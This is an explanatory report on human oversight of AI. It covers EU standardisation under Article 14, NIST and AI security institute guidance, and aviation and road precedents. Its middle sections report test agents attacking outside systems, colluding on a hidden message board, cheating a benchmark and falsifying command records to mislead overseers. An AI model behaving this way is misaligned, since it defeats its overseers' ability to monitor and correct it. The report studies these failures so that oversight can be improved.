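Many headings follow Article 14 closely, such as those on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, moving the system to a safe state, and helping overseers interpret what they see. Others add criteria that Article 14 does not spell out, including the overseer's "reaction timeframe" and "overload and conflict". Both would be relevant to a dispatcher with forty calls an hour.

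The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. The choice between them can determine whether oversight comes in time to prevent harm. For example, a supervisor who reviews patient rankings a day later may improve the system, but cannot help a heart-attack patient who was ranked too low. The draft covers reaction time under risk management, so the provider will presumably have to compare how fast harm develops with how fast a person can respond.

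The heading "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" appears to introduce an exception. One is needed because some systems act faster than any person can. How narrow it is depends on who judges infeasibility and what the provider must do instead. Another section places "limitations on residual risk" where a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. Those limitations could stop the company from selling a poor system with a written warning to dispatchers to be careful.

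The draft also has a section on testing for automation bias. This goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness, and the catalogue of checks by Buscemi and colleagues, in which every check on human oversight examined processes or documents. But the sections on awareness and testing together fill less than a page (p. 21), which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure. The rules on remote biometric identification, for which the legislators had already set a minimum number of reviewers, take up about two pages and cover the reviewers' independence and competence.

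The contents page lists only one table, which matches the draft's clauses to the Act. The draft therefore has no table of minimum review times or maximum error rates for different kinds of system. The text could still include numerical thresholds, but given what the JRC advised, it seems more likely that the drafters tell providers to set their own and record the reasons.

DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. The result of the European enquiry does not appear to be public yet, so it is unclear whether the national bodies approved the text or what changes they wanted.

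The oversight standard will also depend on a companion standard on risk management, because providers are to choose oversight measures based on the risks they identify. The companion draft went to enquiry in May 2026. iTeh's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from a seller of standards, lists 30 March 2027 as the companion standard's planned publication date. The Commission's request expires before then, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it.

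### Skipping the formal vote

The Commission wanted all ten subjects finished by 31 August 2025. In October, after that deadline had passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

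If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish it. The committee holds comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it starts to prepare straight after publication. The announcement does not name the six drafts, so it is unclear whether the one on human oversight is among them.

CEN and CENELEC argued that they had to balance speed with inclusiveness and consensus. The enquiry stays open to every national member and stakeholder, and a majority can still block a draft. Delay also causes problems, because without a standard a small company has only the general wording of Article 14 to work from, and two regulators may read it differently.

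Under the October decision, a standard can be published with a flaw that a minority of countries has already identified. For example, the enquiry could approve the oversight draft even though several countries show that its test for automation bias would pass almost any dispatcher. The weak test would then go into the published standard. If the Commission cited that standard, companies could rely on it until a corrected edition arrived, and systems sold in the meantime might stay in use for years. Critics without a seat in the small drafting group have their best chance to change the text at the enquiry, but the new procedure postpones changes at that stage. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but it would then face the delay that the procedure was meant to avoid.

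The case for hurrying was also stronger in October 2025, when the first high-risk duties were due to start within ten months. Legislators have since postponed them by more than a year, so CEN and CENELEC have more time to hold a formal vote on human oversight.

The secrecy of the process has also drawn criticism. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The law gives the public more access to finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice recognised in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, so a dispatcher's trade union could ask to see the final text without buying it.

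### One standard cited, and later dates

The Commission has cited at least one standard under the AI Act, but it concerns quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and that the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which cites it, took effect through the Official Journal on 14 October. The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es called it the first harmonised standard of its kind.

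EN 18286 specifies how a provider should run the internal system that keeps its products compliant. The ambulance company can now follow an official standard for its procedures and records, but it still has none for what its dispatchers must be able to do.

The missing standards were one of the main reasons for changing the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties:

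- from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency calls;
- from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that the Commission had originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies with experts on the committee cannot delay their own obligations by prolonging the drafting. Article 14 will therefore apply in December 2027 even if the standard is unfinished.

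The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the oversight standard by the end of August 2027 for it to be cited on the day the duties begin, and companies would then have no time to redesign anything.

Many systems will be exempt from the deadline anyway. If a company puts a system on the market before the duties begin, the duties apply only once the company significantly changes the design, and it can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public ambulance service that buys the call-ranking system in 2026 might therefore use it for almost four years before Article 14 applies.

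Without a standard for human oversight, some manufacturers would have to pay for an outside assessor. Certain product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI can do this only if harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, cover all the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight.

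### If the standard is late or too weak

The Commission can respond by refusing to cite a standard or by citing only parts of it. Each standard must include an annex that shows which clauses cover which legal requirements, so the Commission could accept the clauses on overriding an output and leave out a weak test for automation bias. Companies would then get no presumption of conformity on that point. Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a harmonised standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to restrict or withdraw the citation.

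The Commission also has a stronger option, which is to write the rules itself. Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period.

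CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline for the human oversight standard by more than a year. But the Commission would struggle to argue that no standard is expected while a draft is moving through the procedure. It could argue this much more easily if the enquiry rejected the draft.

Common specifications would put the text under public control. The Commission would have to consult the Act's advisory forum, and member state representatives would vote. The JRC would be an obvious source of drafting help. If it took that role, an in-house technical body would be defining adequate oversight directly instead of advising a private committee. Providers would also have less freedom to use other solutions, since they would have to justify them as at least equivalent to the common specifications. If the Commission later cites a standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding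 specifications.

Neither instrument would settle how many calls a dispatcher can safely handle, unless it set rules for what providers must put in their instructions. The Commission could address staffing in the guidelines it must write on Articles 8 to 15 and, since the Omnibus, on the deployer's duties in Article 26. The guidelines will carry no presumption of conformity, but an ambulance service that gave each dispatcher four times the recommended number of calls would be expected to explain why.

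## What do NIST and the AI security institutes say about human oversight of AI agents?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Its main civilian guidance on human oversight is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Few companies used AI *agents* at the time, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Agents can now work for hours, write software, manage email and buy goods. The American and British governments have since set up institutes that test the most advanced models, including those that run agents.

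NIST and the AI security institutes have published a good deal that applies to AI agents, but much less that would show whether the person overseeing them can do the job. That person might be, for example, a supervisor at a travel company who watches forty agents read complaints, check bookings and pay refunds, and who can stop any of them.

### "Defined, assessed, and documented"

NIST's framework consists of outcomes for an organisation to achieve, sorted into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The table shows five outcomes on oversight from the first three functions, as they appear in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

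| Outcome | Operative words | At the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies "define and differentiate" roles in the oversight of AI | The company writes down who watches the agents and who may overrule them |
| Map 2.2 | Information on the system's limits, and on how people may oversee its output, "is documented" | A manual warns that the agents misread group bookings |
| Map 3.4 | Processes for operators' proficiency are "defined, assessed, and documented" | The company trains the supervisor and records the results |
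| Map 3.5 | Processes for human oversight are "defined, assessed, and documented" | The company describes how the supervisor checks refunds, and reviews that procedure |
| Measure 2.6 | The system "is demonstrated to be safe" and its remaining risk is within "the risk tolerance" | Wrong refunds stay below the company's own limit |

"Assessed" is the most demanding verb in Map 3.5, but the assessment is against the organisation's own policy. If the travel company's policy requires the supervisor to check one refund in a thousand, the company can meet this outcome by confirming that the supervisor does so.

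NIST supplies criteria for human oversight and some advice on testing, but no threshold. Measure 2.6 comes closer to one, as it calls for safety metrics that reflect response times when a system fails, but Map 1.5 leaves each organisation to determine its own risk tolerance. A company that tolerates ten wrong refunds a day and one that tolerates a thousand could both comply. Organisations may also choose which parts of the framework to apply, so NIST hardly needs a rule on exceptions.

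NIST deliberately set no minimum for human oversight. In an appendix, its *AI RMF 1.0* describes itself as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and applicable to any AI technology. It adds that some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may need no human oversight. NIST could still have suggested minimums for particular uses.

NIST also acknowledged that little was known about overseers. In the same document, it calls for further studies of how far people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output", and suggests collecting data on how often and why they overrule it. According to a copy on the website myctrl.tools, the reference list for Govern 3.2 includes two critics' work: Elish's on moral crumple zones and Green's review of flawed oversight policies.

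Organisations that use the framework have to write the missing test themselves. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), which cites Govern 3.2, gives reviewers a check to apply before they release anything made with AI. They should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". Oregon asks for more detailed review requirements in higher-risk cases. But the basic check measures a reviewer's willingness to take the blame, so a tired reviewer who missed an error could still pass it honestly.

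NIST is revising the framework, so the next version may say more about agents and the people who watch them.

### From "safety" to "security" to "super intelligence"

The institutes' mandates have changed faster than the framework. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and directed it to focus on risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

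In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI stayed within NIST and continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also became industry's main government contact for such testing, and took on the task of guarding against what the Commerce Department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

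These changes affect which oversight failures the institutes are likely to look for. The British institute no longer focuses on bias, so it is less likely to check whether a supervisor would notice the travel company's agents refusing refunds more often to customers with foreign names. Both institutes have a clear reason to care if an agent breaks into an airline's computers to look up a booking.

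The latest change is mostly in vocabulary. According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI. By mid-October CAISI was publishing under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

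Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still write "AI". The centre's own guidance uses "SI agent" for systems that act autonomously towards a specified goal, whether or not they exceed human abilities, so the refund agents qualify.

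### CAISI's work on agents

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts: CAISI will help industry develop standards for agents and support American leadership in international standards bodies; encourage open-source protocols that let agents work together; and advance research into agents' security and identity. The aim is for people to adopt agents widely and "with confidence". The announcement does not mention human oversight.

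A related consultation, CAISI's request for information on agent security, did cover mechanisms for human supervision, escalation protocols, access controls and accountability, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The travel company might have replied that its agents pass any refund above $500 to the supervisor. CAISI would then know the escalation rule, but not whether the supervisor reads those cases or approves them all without reading them.

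The consultation on security closed on 9 March, and one on a paper about agents' identity closed on 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to AI adoption in finance, health care and education. Participants may well describe human review as an obstacle.

Since then, NIST's publications have mostly been about the agents themselves and attacks on them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. An identity management system could help the supervisor trace a wrong refund to a particular agent, but only after someone has noticed the error. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December.

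NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft for comment on 24 November. "Uplift" normally means how much better people perform a task, often a dangerous one, with AI than without it. Uplift studies measure people as users whom the model helps, not as overseers who might have to stop it.

The agency has also worked on managing incidents, the subject of a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the resulting plans, which include improving monitoring and evidence collection and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clearer responsibilities would help if the travel company and the agents' developer each expected the other to be monitoring the agents.

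### The October guidance on incidents

The most relevant document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, after agents at several companies had broken out of tests that summer. (The NSA is an American intelligence agency, and CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations run agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision", so the agencies assume that supervision is limited.

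They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may serve to define the task or "to ensure human oversight". If a refund agent disables the log that its supervisor reads, that is probably a control incident. The definition does not cover oversight that was too weak to begin with. If the log works but the supervisor never opens it, there is no control incident, because the agent has not compromised anything.

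Several of the practices would make the supervisor's job easier. Developers should give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task clearly, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop agents quickly. They should also run drills for detecting and responding to incidents. The travel company could use a drill to test its supervisor properly, by staging a theft by one of the forty agents and timing how long the supervisor takes to notice. But the agencies set no time limit or pass mark for drills, and they leave severity scores for incidents to future work.

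The agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to know the risks before they decide, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Colorado's rules have similar requirements on authority and information.

The agencies also caution against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. But leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, Chris Painter told Congress in October. Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said they do this because there is too much data for people to sift through. A company that followed the guidance would need some human monitoring, but the agencies do not appear to have said how much.

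### What the institutes measure

Both institutes mainly evaluate models. An international network of institutes has also run a joint exercise on testing agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading the work on cybersecurity. The part on fraud and leaks covered nine languages and examined both how safely models behave as agents and how well models judge the behaviour of agents. The network therefore studied oversight, but with a model as the overseer. The participants were mainly trying to improve their testing methods. The results could help a company choose an automated monitor, but would not show how well a person supervises that monitor.

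Tech Jack Solutions' *NIST CAISI Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that a joint statement from the network urged organisations to keep a human in the loop when they use agents. If this is right, the advice is still far from enough for adequate oversight, since Uber's risk team was also in the loop.

The institutes have mostly published tests of models, but a finding of adequate oversight also requires testing the people who supervise them. There are good reasons to start with the model. A mediocre overseer may be enough if agents almost never misbehave, while even an excellent one will miss a lot if they misbehave constantly. A test of the model also applies to every company that uses it, whereas a test of one company's supervisor is weak evidence about another's.

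### Access by consent

The institutes depend on the laboratories' cooperation. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Shepparton News notes that the British institute also receives models under voluntary agreements. A laboratory could decline to answer an institute's questions about its staff. This is presumably one reason the parliamentary committee that Crick describes wanted the British institute to have statutory powers.

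In the United States, the line between voluntary and compulsory measures became less clear in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

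Export controls restrict who may obtain a technology and don't test whether people supervise it adequately, so the legal basis for the withdrawal doesn't indicate that human oversight was one of the reasons. Outsiders can't easily check whether the government considered it, because the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information. The episode showed that the government can remove a model from the market within days of its release, but it gave developers no oversight standard they could meet to avoid this.

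### When the tester was also the overseer

In July 2026 the British institute had to judge its own supervision after agents attacked real people and organisations on the internet during a test of how well they could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The attacks failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The institute ran the test 122 times, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the activity was more severe than the institute had expected and showed signs of possible deception.

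AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and access to the internet, to find out what they can do. The technical report named five factors that may have contributed to the incident. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, these included the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online.

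The American guidance from October addresses two of these factors by recommending clear limits in the instructions and restricted network access. The British institute had a reason to allow internet access, since without it the test couldn't show everything an agent can do online. Its reason for leaving out the limits is less clear, though it may have wanted to learn how agents behave without them.

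The supervision looks better when response time is measured from discovery than from the agents' first unsanctioned action. Cyber Daily reports that staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and began an investigation within an hour. They then stopped the tests. But the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, so the response may have come three days after the first unsanctioned action. An agency that set a one-hour limit would have to specify when the hour starts, and only the time since the first unsanctioned action matters to the people affected.

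The incident also shows why testing a model cannot establish that oversight is adequate. According to the institute's figures, agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs, at least for these models under these conditions. At that rate, staff who had time to check only half of 1,000 similar runs would miss about 49 runs with misbehaviour if they caught 80% of the cases they checked, and about 70 if they caught 30%. Finding out how many runs staff can check and how much misbehaviour they catch would require testing the staff.

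### METR's seven questions

The largest incident of the summer took place at OpenAI, which was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software through a specified weakness. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

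Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed on seven questions with the company: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

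So neither the outside investigators nor the state agencies publicly judged whether OpenAI's staff had supervised the tests adequately.

| Inquiry | What it examined | Who judged the supervision |
|---|---|---|
| The British institute, on its own tests | What the agents did and what may have contributed | The institute itself |
| METR, on the attack on Hugging Face | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation | Nobody outside OpenAI, because safeguards were out of scope |
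| NIST, NSA and CISA, after the summer's incidents | How companies should prevent and handle incidents | Nobody, because the guidance is general and assesses no company |

METR's questions did differ from the state's. METR tried to find out why the agents acted as they did, while the American agencies wrote about what operators should do. METR's wider proposals for investigating incidents also centre on the agents' "motives" and how training produced them, according to The Decoder. That is valuable for anyone who wants to build a better agent. An investigator of the supervision would have asked different things, such as who was on duty, what their screens showed, and whether anyone had the authority to stop a test at a weekend. (The agents attacked Hugging Face on a Saturday.)

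The period in scope, which OpenAI set at 26 June to 13 July, also left out some relevant events. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they compromised the company's own systems after 13 July. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by the Italian technology company noze, summarises OpenAI's timeline, in which monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and staff linked the activity to OpenAI's agents the next day. The first message on the main board dates from 8 July, 11 days before the alert. noze says nobody outside OpenAI has investigated the events of 19 July.

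METR's report still contains some of the best evidence available on what human overseers of agents face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would total nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full time at 250 words a minute. Painter's point to Congress about the volume of data is therefore hard to dispute, and requiring overseers to have enough time to check every action would rule out tests on this scale.

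The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent in the incident had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one. A supervisor on an ordinary shift will probably do no better than these three specialists, who were looking for deception and still had to defer to their tools to this extent.

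The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made the record of a command differ from what actually ran. In one small test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The cases METR found were experiments and easy to spot, but they show that the system could alter some of the accurate information an overseer needs about it.

### The institutes as arbiters

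The institutes are in some ways well placed to judge oversight. AISI can test models with some of their safety filters turned off, which few outsiders can do, and its staff know from experience how an agent can evade the people running a test. It also published an account of its failure a week after discovering it. That would have been harder for a lab with a product to sell, although OpenAI also disclosed its incident quickly.

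Independent bodies can also obtain access, as METR did, which reduces the state institutes' advantage. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR acknowledged worrying about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. State institutes that rely on voluntary agreements also have reason to avoid discouraging companies.

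Johnson cites critics who say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and who ask why the companies do not use established security firms. Those firms would know how to trace a break-in, but not necessarily how to tell whether a person can supervise a thousand agents, which is a question for human factors specialists. The October guidance recommends independent external auditors, but the companies are free to ignore it, and an auditor allowed to examine only the agents will learn little about the people supervising them.

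A more serious objection to the institutes is that governments can change their mandates. Ministers redirected AISI in a day, and the Commerce Department did the same to its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI must also encourage companies to adopt agents, so a finding that nobody can supervise them adequately would undermine part of its mission. An institute with a mandate fixed in law would be harder to redirect. If it also had the right to enter a laboratory, it could stage an agent's escape during a real test, without warning the staff, and record how long they took to notice and stop it.

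## How have aviation, road and medical agencies judged whether a person can supervise a machine?

Aviation and road-safety agencies have judged for decades whether people can supervise machines, and accident investigators have compared some of those judgements with what pilots and drivers did. Medical regulators face a similar question when software advises a doctor. In three American cases, an agency used its view of human ability to decide how much protection a system needed, whether its maker had to change it, or whether to review it at all.

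### The pilot who acts immediately

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and at steep angles to the oncoming air they tended to push the nose up. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added an automatic trim system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). (The FAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, approves American aircraft designs.)

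The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, later examined how Boeing had assessed the system. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from just one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air triggered it. MCAS then tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

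Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing chose it by assuming that the crew would readily recognise the problem, would need no exceptional skill to counter it, and would take "immediate action".

The criterion was therefore an "immediate" response by the pilot. The FAA's flight-test guidance allowed manufacturers to assume such a response, and the passage the NTSB quotes gives no figure in seconds. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the House Transportation Committee gave the working assumption as four seconds. The committee also disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

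Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, which allowed a simpler design. If it had assumed a slow or confused pilot, it would probably have had to put the hazard in a more severe class, and a design that relied on a single sensor would have been much harder to defend.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the broken sensor that might cause the movement. A false reading from that sensor also shakes the control column, which is the stall warning, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. A crew in the air would therefore have had to diagnose several problems, some of which pointed to other checklists, instead of the one problem the pilots in the simulator had.

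On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times. All 189 people on board died.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews what a false sensor reading might look like and instructed them to cut power to the automatic trim and leave it off. The directive did not require a change to MCAS. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same kind of failure. They discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the switches were apparently on again, and MCAS made one more nose-down input. All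 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

After the first crash, the FAA improved what Sterz and colleagues call the crew's epistemic access, but not their causal power. The Ethiopian pilots seem to have known the right procedure, but it still left them struggling to control the aircraft.

### Who checked the assumption

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on the agency's behalf. The agency can't employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who designed a system usually know it best. But the arrangement works only if those employees can speak freely and the FAA knows which parts to check itself.

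A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification of the MAX's flight control system and published the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) seven months after the second crash. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had too "limited involvement", to assess Boeing's proposals properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority. Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

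Delegation explains only part of the failure. The assumption that pilots would respond immediately was in the FAA's own guidance, so a larger team of FAA engineers might also have accepted it. The NTSB therefore concentrated on the method of assessment. Its seven recommendations asked the FAA, among other things, to make Boeing reassess the aircraft taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, to require the same for other airliners, and to develop validated ways of testing assumptions about pilots.

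The need for such methods was known by 2002. That year, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error for a particular design, and described the existing qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory". The problem was still unsolved when the FAA approved the MAX 15 years later.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator had expected. The NTSB added that it did not analyse the pilots' own actions in its recommendations. That limit was sensible, because whether these crews could have done better is a separate question from whether an ordinary crew would do what the certification required.

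The FAA set up an independent board of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the trim among the safety issues. By the time the aircraft returned to service in November 2020, Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and to leave the pilot enough control to counter it with the column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The redesign mostly reduced the pilot's work, which suggests that the agency no longer trusted the old assumption, at least for this system.

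Congress changed the wider certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who certify on its behalf, and a manufacturer may not interfere with their work. The act also barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, a rule that the MAX's confusing alerts had helped to prompt. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval then, and Congress made the first important exception to the rule for them, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

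### Hands on the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the driver nor the car had braked.

Two American agencies examined the crash. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished first. It can make manufacturers recall cars with safety defects. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect, though the agency stressed that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

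NHTSA calculated that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. It said distraction lasting that long was uncommon but foreseeable, and asked Tesla which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to address the unreasonable risk from such misuse.

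The main safeguard was a sensor that measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a time that varied with the road and traffic, the car displayed a warning. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later, and after another five seconds the car began to slow down. At 74 miles an hour, the speed of the Williston crash, a car travels almost a kilometre in the 30 seconds between the first warning and the start of slowing. Tesla had revised the timings by then, and had added a penalty that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the journey if a driver kept ignoring the warnings.

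NHTSA also reported that crashes per mile had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed the steering function. This was weak evidence about supervision because the figures covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was in use, and only about a third of the cars had driven any distance before the installation.

The NTSB published its own report on the Williston crash in September 2017. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. At one point it detected no hands for almost six minutes. The NTSB called steering force a "poor surrogate" for attention, because driving is mostly a visual task and someone can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It asked manufacturers to find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged, and to prevent drivers from using systems like Autopilot on roads the systems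 were not designed for.

NHTSA and the NTSB had much of the same evidence about the crash but used different criteria. NHTSA's was close to a design rule, since it examined whether the system worked as designed and whether Tesla had planned for misuse. The NTSB asked whether the design kept drivers attentive, which is closer to an outcome rule.

The NTSB sent its recommendation on driver engagement to six carmakers. It later rated five of the responses acceptable and one unacceptable. In February 2020, Sumwalt said publicly that Tesla was the company that had not replied.

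### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA came to accept the NTSB's criterion after studying many more crashes. Starting in 2021, it reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was irrelevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

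For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
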